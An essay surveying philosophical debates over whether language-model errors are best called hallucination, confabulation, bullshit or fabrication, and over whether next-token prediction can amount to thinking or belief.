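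In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who works on computing in the humanities, argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that "hallucination" is both an imprecise metaphor and a highly stigmatizing one. Their first criticism overlaps with the objections about perception. The stigma objection is separate and would hold even if the metaphor were perfect, because the worry is that people will associate a symptom of mental illness with an untrustworthy machine. Defining hallucination can't settle whether readers make that association.

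### Calling every output a hallucination

Hicks and his colleagues point out in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that a person who hallucinates usually perceives well the rest of the time. Their example is Macbeth, whose eyesight is normally reliable but goes wrong when he sees a dagger floating towards him. ChatGPT, by contrast, they argue, does the same thing whether the statement it produces is true or false.

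Andrej Karpathy, who in 2015 had mentioned a network "hallucinating" a web address, wrote in a post on X in December 2023 that hallucination is, in a sense, all that language models do. He called them "dream machines" that users direct with prompts, and said that people complain of hallucination only when a dream turns out to be false. He put search engines at the other extreme. In his terms they do not dream at all, because they only return existing documents and so never produce anything new.

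This is partly right. The same loop of forward passes and sampling produced "March 14" for Albert Einstein and for the invented botanist. No separate routine runs when a statement is going to be false.

But if "hallucination" covers every output, it can't pick out errors. Calling a reply a hallucination gives a user no reason to check it more carefully than any other, and a hospital that wanted fewer errors couldn't track them by counting hallucinations. Anyone who adopts the wide sense needs a second word for false outputs. Karpathy more or less conceded this later in the same post, where he said that people really want an assistant that doesn't hallucinate, and returned to the ordinary meaning to discuss how to build one.

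Whether two processes count as the same also depends on how closely one looks. A student who knows the answer to a multiple-choice question and a student who is guessing both put a cross in a box, but a teacher who wanted to predict their marks in next week's test would need to know which one was guessing. In the invented example, the model gave "March" a probability of 98% for Einstein and 12% for Ellingsen. That is already a difference in process, and measurements inside networks may find others.

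The neuroscientist Anil Seth has popularised the idea that ordinary human perception is a "controlled hallucination", a phrase he credits to others. This sounds very like Karpathy's claim about models. On Seth's view, the brain constantly predicts what is causing the signals from the senses and corrects its predictions when they don't match those signals. What a person sees is the brain's current best guess. A hallucination in the ordinary sense occurs when the signals no longer constrain the guesses.

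Seth's phrase "controlled hallucination" avoids the problem of covering everything, because "controlled" keeps a contrast that "hallucination" alone no longer makes. Anyone who applies the phrase to language models has to say what the control is. During pre-training, an obvious candidate is the next token, which is hidden from the model and then used to correct each prediction. That correction has stopped by the time people use the finished model. The remaining control comes from the prompt, any documents or search results, and whatever the weights have kept from training.

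On that reading, thousands of texts control the model's answer about Einstein, while only the general pattern of birthdays controls its answer about Ellingsen. This seems more useful than calling both answers dreams. But it doesn't exactly separate false statements from true ones, since a lucky guess would be uncontrolled but true, and a falsehood copied from a web page would be controlled. The comparison also doesn't imply that models have experiences. Seth's theory is about how conscious perception works in people and animals, and a structure of prediction and correction could exist without consciousness.

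### Two kinds of confabulation

In its narrow clinical sense, confabulation is a kind of false memory. A patient with severe amnesia who has spent a week in hospital may describe a day at the office when a doctor asks about yesterday. The patient isn't lying. Pantsar and Fabry use the philosopher Sarah Robins's definition, in which a person confabulates when they seem to remember something but the apparent memory has no relation to any event in their past. Any resemblance to a real event is coincidental.

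The broad sense of confabulation includes invented explanations of one's own conduct. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, and people tended to choose the one furthest to the right. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti and the psychologist Rochelle Cox offer a working definition that covers such cases. A person who confabulates tells a story that is inaccurate or badly supported, sincerely believes it, and may defend it against counterarguments.

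These senses apply to different outputs of a language model. The answer "March 14" to a question about Ellingsen's birthday resembles a false memory. If the user then asks how the model knows, and it replies that it found the date in an obituary in a botanical journal, that reply resembles the shoppers' account of the stockings. A model could often do one and rarely do the other, so a claim that models "confabulate" is incomplete unless it specifies which sense is meant. The broad sense is also the relevant one for written reasoning, which may be a false account of what determined an answer.

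Andrew Smith, Felix Greaves and Trishan Panch argued for the term "confabulation" in the journal *PLOS Digital Health* in 2023. They reasoned that a language model has no senses, so its errors can't be false perceptions and are more like mistaken reconstructions shaped by existing knowledge and context. Edwards, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, gave much the same reason when he wrote that there is "a creative gap-filling principle at work".

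Peiqi Sui and colleagues went further in 2024 and argued that confabulation can be valuable. They compared true and false replies in several hallucination benchmarks and found that the false ones were, on average, more like stories and more coherent. They linked this to the way people use stories to make sense of things. The finding would be the same even if the process that produced the replies had nothing in common with human confabulation, so it supports the word "confabulation" only as a description of the replies.

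Pantsar and Fabry complain that the meaning of "confabulation", like that of "hallucination", is unclear, and the complaint is more convincing for "confabulation". Clinicians apply the word to patients who insist that a relative is an impostor and to blind patients who deny that they are blind. Researchers also apply it to young children, to hypnotised adults and to ordinary participants in studies of decision-making. It is hard to find one feature that all these people share and that a chatbot might also have.

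Restricting "confabulation" to false memory would make the term clearer, but Pantsar and Fabry think that it would then no longer fit, because what chatbots do is too different from false memory. False memory in their sense involves seeming to recall an episode from one's own life, and chatbots have no such episodes to recall. They add that people seem to confabulate to make sense of events that matter to them, and that nothing suggests chatbots have this purpose.

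The point about episodes may be too strict. Morris Moscovitch and Brenda Melo reported in 1997 that patients who confabulated about their own lives also did so about historical events, and a false answer about history is much closer to what a chatbot produces. Belief is probably a bigger obstacle to calling chatbot errors "confabulation". On Bortolotti and Cox's definition, people who confabulate believe what they say, but the probabilities behind "March 14" for Ellingsen looked more like ignorance than belief. Edwards could fairly reply that he was only comparing how gaps get filled, but "confabulation" would then no longer have its clinical meaning.

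Hicks and his colleagues object that "confabulation" suggests a model fills gaps only when it says something false, although it predicts the next token in every case. Karpathy made the same observation, and the same answer applies, since a model asked for Einstein's birthday has hardly any gap to fill.

Pantsar and Fabry noted in 2024 that "confabulation" was less common than "hallucination". In the abstract of the later version of their article, in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, they name "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" as the two most popular metaphors and leave out "confabulation".

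### Frankfurt's definition and the case against ChatGPT

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, which became a bestselling short book in 2005. A liar needs some view about what is true in order to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether a claim is true or false. For example, a job applicant who has spent five minutes on a company's website may praise its "unique culture" without knowing or caring whether it has one, and the claim may even be true.

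According to Frankfurt, the applicant need not deceive anyone about the company. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The applicant wants the interviewer to think he is reporting an opinion, when he is only trying to get a job.

So Frankfurt's account has two parts, indifference to truth and an attempt to hide that indifference. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, whose 2024 article is also called *ChatGPT is bullshit*, pull them apart. They define bullshit in general as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is "hard" bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what they are up to, and "soft" bullshit if there is no such intention. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

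1. An utterance is bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Developers design a language model to produce likely, human-sounding text. They do not design it to represent the world accurately.
3. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that they are about sounding convincing.
4. Either way it is indifferent to truth, so everything it produces is at least soft bullshit, including the true statements.

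They are more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. They use Dennett's intentional stance to describe it as if it had aims. A chatbot's job is to sound like someone taking part in a conversation, so they argue that it aims to make readers think the text came from a being with beliefs, and that this deceives them about what it is doing.

If, as Hicks and colleagues argue, the same process produces true and false replies without regard for truth, then a run of true ones is a poor reason to stop checking. They also think the word "hallucination" leads engineers to the wrong remedy. If a model were misperceiving the world, connecting it to a good database should fix the problem, but they report that early attempts had disappointing results.

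Step 1 is a definition and step 3 is reasoning about intentions, but step 2 relies on the testable premise that nothing in the system tracks truth. Without that premise, the way developers train a model doesn't show that the finished model is indifferent to truth. The premise could hold for one model and fail for another.

### Does anything in the system track truth?

In one sense of tracking, an answer tracks the truth if it would have been different had the facts been different. If Einstein had been born on 20 June, encyclopedias and biographies would give that date, a model trained on them would have learned it, and the reply would very probably be "June 20". If Ellingsen had been born on 20 June, nothing in the training text would have changed and neither would the reply. In this sense, only the answer about Einstein tracks the truth, by way of the training text.

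Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares a language model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, not to geographic north, but it still helps people find north. Similarly, a model that picks the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also picks the word that makes the sentence true. How well this indirect tracking works depends on the training data and later training. It fails for facts that hardly anyone has written down, as a compass does near the magnetic pole.

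Hicks and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They grant that people write true sentences more often than chance, so a model that imitates people will too. They regard this as incidental, and point out that good human bullshit also contains a fair amount of truth. So part of the disagreement is about whether tracking the truth matters if that isn't the system's purpose.

Post-training makes "incidental" harder to defend. The philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied to the Glasgow article in the same journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*, in 2025, and Wyatt sets out their case in *Output first*, a conference talk from July 2026. They argue, among other things, that developers fine-tune some models for correctness and that these models do appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. If developers reward a model for being right,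 the training selects partly for being right. Behavioural tests and measurements of networks are needed to establish how far this has succeeded, and whether a model's internal activity differs between what it knows and what it is guessing.

Evidence that models track truth would undermine the Glasgow argument, but it would not show that they never produce bullshit, because bullshit may not require indifference to truth. The philosopher Florian Cova (2024) discusses a joke in which a diner at a pompous restaurant orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name is bullshit, but whoever wrote the menu chose it to fit the dish, and an experienced customer could work out what was coming. Cova concludes that bullshit is defined less by disregard for truth than by seeming much more valuable than it is. By that standard, a chatbot's essay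 could be bullshit even if every sentence in it were accurate.

### Can a machine be indifferent?

Other critics attack the definition in step 1, or the way Hicks and colleagues apply it. Nobody calls a rock a bullshitter, even though it doesn't care about truth. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* agrees with Hicks and colleagues that language models can't tell when they are right, but rejects the word "bullshit", arguing that only something able to regard the truth can disregard it.

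Hicks and colleagues anticipated the objection that a rock has no concern for truth either. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like attempts to state facts, and that its makers designed it to do so. This explains why people are interested in calling a chatbot a bullshitter, but it doesn't show that having no attitude to the truth amounts to being indifferent to it. A more cautious version of their view sets attitudes aside and considers only whether the system checks a claim before giving it as the answer to a factual question. A model that samples a date straight from its probabilities would fail this test, and a product that first looked up the date in a reliable source would pass. Whether a chatbot produces bullshit would then depend on how its makers have set it up, and could change when they update it.

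Pantsar and Fabry think that even calling a chatbot's output soft bullshit treats the machine too much like a person. Hicks and colleagues write that ChatGPT is "engaged in the business of" producing statements, and their definition mentions the speaker's agenda. Pantsar and Fabry reply that a chatbot is not engaged in anything and has no agenda. They may be right about engagement, but their objection about the agenda seems weaker, because the definition of soft bullshit only requires that the speaker not intend to mislead anyone about an agenda, and something with no agenda meets that requirement trivially.

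Pantsar and Fabry have a better argument against the charge of hard bullshit. Hicks and colleagues define hard bullshit by an intention to mislead, but they support the charge by noting that people can usefully describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions, which is different from its actually intending to mislead. Hicks and colleagues also shift from the program to the people who built it. Pantsar and Fabry know of no evidence that OpenAI's developers set out to deceive users about what kind of thing they were talking to, and any such evidence would concern the developers' intentions rather than ChatGPT's.

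Routledge thinks language models lack the motive that bullshit requires. Frankfurt thought bullshit dangerous because the bullshitter pursues some other goal at the expense of truth. An actor rehearsing a part is also indifferent to the truth of the lines, but nobody would call that bullshitting. The longer version of Routledge's case, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), argues that earlier replies to the Glasgow article, including Gunkel and Coghlan's, answer it only in part or not on its own terms. He also thinks the word "bullshit" does harm in universities, where it encourages teachers to ban AI instead of showing students how to question its output. He suggests narrower words for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for confident, baseless explanations.

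### Judging the output instead

Gunkel and Coghlan want to keep the word "bullshit" but apply it to outputs rather than to the process that produced them. An output would count as bullshit if it were false, exaggerated, illogical, very shallow or falsely profound. This avoids any claim about what a machine cares about. It also means that only some outputs are bullshit, whereas on the Glasgow account all of them are, which is the same problem that Karpathy's wide sense of "hallucination" has.

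In one example, Wyatt asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth and gets a list of articles that don't exist. In another, he asks Claude to review a draft as a stern referee would, and the review identifies serious flaws that he had missed. Hicks and colleagues have to call both outputs bullshit, though the word would be natural for the list and odd for the review.

Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This short definition sorts his examples correctly, but it also includes much that Frankfurt meant to exclude. A careful witness who makes an honest mistake about the colour of a car hasn't furthered the inquiry, but few people would call the mistake bullshit. Because Wyatt's definition ignores the speaker's attitude, it applies to machines without controversy, but it also makes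 "bullshit" mean something close to "useless".

We can compare the candidate terms by applying each to four replies about birthdays. In the fourth, the model happens to sample the botanist's real birthday, 9 October.

| Reply | Hallucination as plausible falsehood | Hallucination as every output | Confabulation as filling a gap | Bullshit as indifference (Hicks and colleagues) | Bullshit as unhelpful output (Wyatt) |
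|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "March 14" for Einstein | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "March 14" for Ellingsen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong date copied from a web page | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "October 9" for Ellingsen, by luck | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Only "confabulation" groups the lucky guess with the unlucky one and leaves out the other two replies. Robins's definition has the same result for people, since an apparent memory that matches the past by coincidence is still a confabulation. This grouping is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because the model had equally little basis for both dates. But nobody can tell from the reply alone whether the word applies. An evaluator can check a date against a register of births, but has to know something about the model to find out whether it was filling a gap.

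### Fabrication, mirage and error

"Fabrication" was popular with the language researchers whom Narayanan Venkit and colleagues surveyed. It suits invented references and court cases very well, but it suits a wrong year for a real treaty less well, since only a detail is wrong. The word avoids suggesting illness or perception, but it does suggest intent. "Fabricate" can simply mean "make", as in "fabricate a steel beam", but when people say that someone fabricated evidence, they mean that it was deliberate.

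The term "mirage" attributes the mistake to the reader rather than the model. In a road mirage, hot air bends light from the sky, and a driver mistakes the bright patch for water. The patch is real and a camera can photograph it, but the driver's conclusion is wrong. The comparison fits a reader who sees fluent text and assumes that knowledge lies behind it. "Mirage" is a poor name for the false sentence, because the sentence is false even if no one believes it.

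Pantsar and Fabry recommend plain words such as "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" and "wrong". False output usually isn't a bug in the software engineering sense of a program not running as its programmers intended, because a system that predicts from general patterns will get some things wrong while running normally. For the same reason, they find "error" slightly misleading in its engineering sense and prefer "issue". Their own title includes the word "mistakes", though, and in ordinary speech a mistake is something people make while trying to get a thing right. Hicks and colleagues object to that word as well. It is hard to find a noun for a false statement that never implies an attempt to make a true one.

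Pantsar and Fabry also ask what the metaphors add to plain words. One answer is that "wrong" is too broad. A model can be wrong because its source was wrong, its information is out of date, it made a calculation error, or it invented something. People often use "hallucination" for the last of these. It's useful to have a name for that kind of error, but "invented" also identifies it, and most readers already know what the word means.

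### What a metaphor needs, and whether a term can outgrow it

A metaphor is a good one if the target has the features that people carry over from the source. No metaphor matches its source in every respect, since one that did would be a literal description. "Virus" works for software because people carry over copying and spreading, which the software does. It would have been a bad word if it had led people to believe that medicine could treat an infected computer.

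So whether a metaphor succeeds depends partly on its audience. Readers who take "hallucination" to mean only that a chatbot can present something non-existent as real have learned something true, but they are misled if they conclude that the machine normally sees the world clearly and has had a brief lapse. Conceptual analysis can list the conclusions that a word invites, but finding out which ones people draw takes experiments with readers. Pantsar and Fabry fear that many will take the word literally. They say everyone knows that a thermostat doesn't want anything, but people may be less sure about chatbots. They also suspect that companies like "hallucination" because it draws attention away from a weakness in the product, but they have no evidence for this.

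Technical terms can lose their original associations. In physics, holding a heavy suitcase still does no work on it, however tiring it is. Physicists aren't misled by the word "work" because they share one definition, learn it early and calculate with it. A researcher who defines a hallucination as a plausible false statement, and draws conclusions only from that definition, is using the word in the same way. The objection that models can't perceive doesn't identify a flaw in that researcher's results.

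"Hallucination" has not reached this point across the field. The audits of its use found that it has no agreed meaning and that fewer papers now define it. Its new sense also appears alongside the original one more often than is the case with "work" or "virus", because many people who write about false output write about medicine. A psychiatric clinic that tests a chatbot on patients' notes may need to report that one summary correctly recorded a patient's hallucination and that another contained a "hallucinated" one, which the patient never had.

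## Conceptual analysis: whether prediction can be thinking

The argument that a language model only predicts the next token, so it does not think, is most persuasive when "predicts" refers to the training objective, because nobody disputes how developers pre-train a model. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. A system trained to predict the next token can learn nothing that counts as thinking.
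3. The model can do only what it learned in training.
4. So the model does not think.

People who use the argument usually state premise 1 and leave out premise 2. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this kind of omission the "redescription fallacy". The fallacy is to conclude that a system lacks an ability because a less impressive description, such as "linear algebra" or "statistics", also fits what it does. They hold that the conclusion follows only with evidence that no system that fits that description could have the ability.

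Premise 1 also leaves out post-training, in which developers adjust a model to answer questions. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, by Grzankowski and colleagues, likens such a model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy after children played with it and its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, remains a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers have kept the formula they designed for driving water out of machinery. The comparison is a good reason to drop the word "only", but it doesn't show that a model thinks, since engineers also adjust search engines to answer questions.

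### The case for the missing premise

The best defence of premise 2 starts from what training rewards. Shanahan (2022) gives three prompts in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". A reader sees a fact about the world, a fact about a novel, and a familiar rhyme. Pre-training treats all three alike because it selects for whatever matches the text, so it favours a falsehood if people often write it.

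Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues added an argument about how language is learned in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots". Children learn to talk among people who are trying to tell them things, and have to work out what those people mean. A model's training data contains only the words. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He argued that the trail does not depict Churchill, however good the likeness, because the ant has never seen him. If Bender and colleagues are right, a model's paragraph that looks like reasoning likewise only resembles it. This argument does not depend on models making mistakes, so better models would not refute it.

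### Why prediction may require more

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that "predicting the next token" is a very general description of many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model may fail to learn reasoning from such examples, but the objective doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

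Evolution is a useful comparison. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants and does not reward valid inference for its own sake. It still produced animals that reason, presumably because reasoning helped them survive. A process that selects for one thing can therefore produce other abilities, such as the human ability to do mathematics.

The ant is a flawed analogy for a network because nothing corrected the ant when its trail strayed from Churchill's nose, whereas every digit in the training data to which a network gives a low probability raises the loss and changes the weights.

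Grzankowski and colleagues argue that to explain away a mental description, a rival explanation must compete with the mental one and be better than it. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of nerve cells why someone picked up an umbrella without showing that the person didn't expect rain. "It predicts the next token" is also a rather uninformative explanation, because it fits any output a model might produce, right or wrong.

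They concede that the "only prediction" argument works well in one case. Models can produce reports of conscious experience because their training text is full of such reports, so we don't need to suppose that the models have experiences. I expect this explanation to work much less well for a multiplication problem that appears nowhere in the training text, because the network then has to find the answer somehow. The argument is therefore much stronger against claims that models feel than against claims that they reason.

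A satisfactory version of premise 2 would prove that models cannot do something that thinking requires. Complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem needs, has produced some limits of this kind. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites results showing that a model which writes out intermediate steps can solve problems that require too many sequential steps for a single forward pass. But a limit on the problems one pass can solve does not prove that nothing a model learns is thinking.

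### Stoljar and Zhang's argument from rationality

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang take a different route to the same conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT, if it thought, would not be. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, describe the details in order to criticise them. With the assumptions spelled out, the argument has eight steps:

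1. Thinking involves inference, which means moving from some beliefs (the premises) to another (the conclusion).
2. An inference is correct only if the premises entail the conclusion or support it.
3. A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct.
4. If ChatGPT thinks, its premises are about tokens, such as how often "yellow" follows "bananas are".
5. Premises about tokens neither entail nor support conclusions about the world, such as that bananas are yellow.
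6. So if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
7. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are.
8. So ChatGPT does not think.

Step 7 requires only that thinkers be rational by and large, so it allows for ordinary human mistakes. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining someone who never responds correctly to evidence. They think it is better to deny that this individual is a thinker than to call them a completely irrational one.

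Step 5 is doubtful as it stands. An archaeologist who finds a thousand clay tablets describing a spring flood has evidence about the river as well as the tablets, because the writers had seen the flood. Similarly, the fact that people often write "bananas are yellow" is some evidence about bananas. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that the archaeologist also believes that scribes generally recorded what they saw. That is a belief about the world, and according to step 4, ChatGPT has no premises about the world.

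So the argument depends heavily on step 4, which is easy to confuse with the true claim that a model receives only tokens. Only patterns of light reach a person's eyes, but the person forms beliefs about cups and doors. Millière and Buckner similarly reply that Stoljar and Zhang's argument loses force if a model can represent things beyond language. They cite work by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière on how this might happen. When developers reward factually accurate replies, they select for internal states that help the model get facts right, which may give those states the function of tracking facts.

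The eight steps also leave room for a model that thinks about words. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang also allow for correct inferences whose conclusions are about tokens. A system that concluded that "yellow" was the likely next word would usually be right, and so would be rational about words. The argument could then establish at most that ChatGPT does not think about the world.

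Goldstein argues for a different limit on rationality in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He claims that any next-word predictor asked for probabilities about the world will give incoherent ones, so somebody could offer it a set of bets that it would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss. If he is right, models can never be perfectly rational. But people's probability judgements are also sometimes incoherent, as when they rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, so thinking can hardly require perfect rationality.

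### Irrational inference is still inference

Gottlieb and colleagues reject step 7. They argue that anyone being irrational is making incorrect inferences, that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is thinking. An irrational model would therefore be a thinker. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong still takes the pupil to have made one.

Gottlieb and colleagues check the claim that a bad inference is still an inference against three theories. Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers only if they take their premises to support the conclusion, which people can do wrongly. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that inference follows a formal rule built into the mind. That rule might be a bad one. For example, a mind could be built to conclude that it rained because the ground is wet and rain makes the ground wet. Buckner counts some judgements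 of similarity as inferences, including those of lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. Gottlieb and colleagues add that a lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked in the head has still made an inference, although a bad one.

This shows that a thinker can make mistakes, which Stoljar and Zhang already accept. It is less clear that a thinker could be wrong every time. Someone can make one illegal move and still be playing chess, though badly, but probably not if all their moves are illegal. Stoljar and Zhang could similarly say that something that always gets its inferences wrong is probably not inferring.

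Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory allows for a thinker who is nearly always wrong, because the rule may be built in even if errors keep the mind from following it, though other theories may not allow for one. For language models, the question arises only if step 4 (that all their premises are about tokens) is true, because that would make every conclusion they draw about the world a mistake.

### Association and the test for it

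Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models make inferences at all. In their view, if the models think, they probably think only by association.

Suppose a woman in London hears that next year's conference will be in Paris. The name makes her think of France by association, because she has met the two together so often. She also infers that the conference is in France, since Paris is in France, and looks up trains. Both the association and the inference lead from Paris to France, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart. Then a colleague mentions that the organisers meant Paris, Texas. She drops the conclusion and stops looking up trains, but the name "Paris" still makes her think of France, and argument won't change that.

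Psychologists change associations in other ways. In extinction, an experimenter repeatedly presents one thing without the other, such as a bell without food, until the link fades. In counterconditioning, the experimenter attaches a new reward or penalty, as when a shock collar stops a dog from trying to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore count a step from one mental state to another as associative if extinction or counterconditioning can change it directly and reasons cannot. They then consider four ways to change what a model does.

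| Method | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" trains on Wikipedia and stops following "sleep" with "furiously" | Extinction |
| Fine-tuning on human ratings | Low scores stop a model from replying "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random | Answers to "Where is Paris?" become more varied | Not a direct change, much like an electrode in a brain |
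| Chatting | Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model pairs 4 with 9 | Not a change made by reasons |

Gottlieb and colleagues' most important verdict is that a model isn't responding to reasons when it chats. If a user tells a chatbot that the conference is in Paris, Texas, it will normally stop suggesting trains from London, as the woman did. They admit that learning from a prompt doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that a consideration can be someone's reason only if they believe it, and that a model's beliefs (if it has any) are in its weights, which chatting doesn't change.

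This conclusion seems hasty, because Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. A judgement about this year's conference could be a pattern of activity that lasts for one conversation, without any change in the weights. People with severe amnesia may remember nothing of a conversation afterwards, yet during it they can follow an argument and give up a conclusion, and nobody would call that mere association.

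The criterion also seems bound to classify any model with fixed weights as associative, because training counts as extinction or counterconditioning and chatting cannot count as giving reasons. If a network had learned a general procedure for long division, further training on wrong answers would damage that procedure just as it would damage an association, so the criterion would classify both as associative. Children also learn division partly by having their answers marked right or wrong, but they are reasoning when they use it.

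Gottlieb and colleagues argue more cautiously about the network's attention layers. They consider whether a message might change a model's reasoning by redirecting its attention. They reply that attention is rational only when an inference guides it, so we would first have to know whether the model makes inferences. This is a fair point, but it leaves that question open, so it does not support the claim that models probably only associate.

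*Language and Thought* (2025) defends nearly the opposite view, that large language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many domains. It adds that even a model that repeated a stored text would face a very hard inference problem in choosing which text to repeat. Gottlieb and colleagues reply to arguments from performance that a task can require inference without the whole system making the inference. Seeing, for example, requires the brain to infer the shapes of objects from ambiguous patterns of light, but the early visual system does this, and we don't say that the person made an inference.

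### Predicting behaviour and looking for beliefs

Dennett's intentional stance is the least demanding of the main theories of belief. On this view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour better than simpler descriptions do. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are vegetarian and later asks for a recipe. Anyone who assumes the chatbot believes the user avoids meat will predict that it won't suggest chicken, while someone who had only the weights would have to run the network to find out.

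Some failures make such predictions less reliable. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues describe how models in 2024 still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the surgeon was a man. An observer who assumed that the model had understood the altered story would have made the wrong prediction.

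People make similar mistakes. Many will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah. We still say they have beliefs about the story. The intentional stance doesn't specify how many failures rule out a belief, so tests have to show how far predictions based on the belief hold when the wording changes.

Critics object that good predictions are not enough. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous table of all possible exchanges. It would be as easy to predict as an intelligent person, but most people would deny that it thinks. Current models are not such machines. Millière and Buckner point out that these models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But if Block's machine doesn't think, then whether a system thinks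 depends on what happens inside it as well as on its output.

Other theories therefore require internal states that serve as beliefs. A representation can be a belief only if it can be wrong. If a frog's nerve cell responds to flies and occasionally to bees, these theories must explain why it is mistaken about the bee rather than correctly detecting "a fly or a bee". A common answer is that the cell's function is to detect flies, because evolution selected it for catching them. In a model, training would have to supply the corresponding function.

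Millière and Buckner summarise four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose for a belief-like state in a language model. The examples below apply them to the sentence "Burundi is south of Rwanda".

- **Accuracy:** the state should generally distinguish truths like this one from falsehoods.
- **Coherence:** if it marks the sentence as true, it should mark "Burundi is not south of Rwanda" as false.
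- **Uniformity:** the method that reads the state for geography should also work for medicine or history.
- **Use:** the state should affect what the model goes on to write.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that some published methods for detecting a model's beliefs fail when the test sentences are negated. That could mean that the methods are poor or that the model lacks the beliefs, and the conditions alone can't determine which.

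By these conditions, the model that printed "March 14" for the invented botanist Mara Ellingsen may have had no belief about her birthday. The 12% probability it gave "March" is not clearly a degree of belief either. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street point out that it is a probability for a piece of text, and that nobody has justified the further step from there to confidence in a fact.

David Chalmers proposes a research programme called "propositional interpretability". Researchers would look for states in AI systems that play roughly the same role as beliefs and desires, even if they lack some features of the human versions. One aim is to keep a running log of what an AI system believes, wants and supposes. Such a log would let researchers look for beliefs without first deciding whether the system has a mind like a person's.

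Thinking requires more than having beliefs. An encyclopedia that had beliefs but never combined them would not be thinking. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes steps that depend on particular content from steps that work for any content. Continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the particular words, while concluding B from A and "if A then B" works whatever A and B are. For anyone who associates thinking with general reasoning, a model would need steps that work across subjects, as well as states that resemble beliefs, to count as thinking.

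### Consciousness, bodies and a shared world

Some philosophers hold that only conscious things think. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some argue that these models lack features that leading theories of consciousness require, such as feedback loops that sustain internal states. Others think that consciousness depends on the detailed workings of living bodies, which would exclude any computer.

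These views don't settle whether a model thinks unless thinking requires consciousness, and many philosophers deny that it does. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious. That assumption fits the common experience of giving up on a crossword clue and having the answer come to mind an hour later. If thinking does require consciousness, tests of reasoning don't show whether a model thinks, and a model's claims to be conscious are weak evidence because its training text explains them.

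People who say that thinking requires a body often mean that it requires contact with the things words refer to. A person who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary could follow definitions from one unfamiliar word to another forever. A model trained only on text appears to be in the same position. Mollo and Millière deny that a body is either necessary or sufficient for representing the world. On their account, whether a state represents the world depends on whether learning selected it for keeping track of things outside language, so a robot with a camera could still fail to represent the world.

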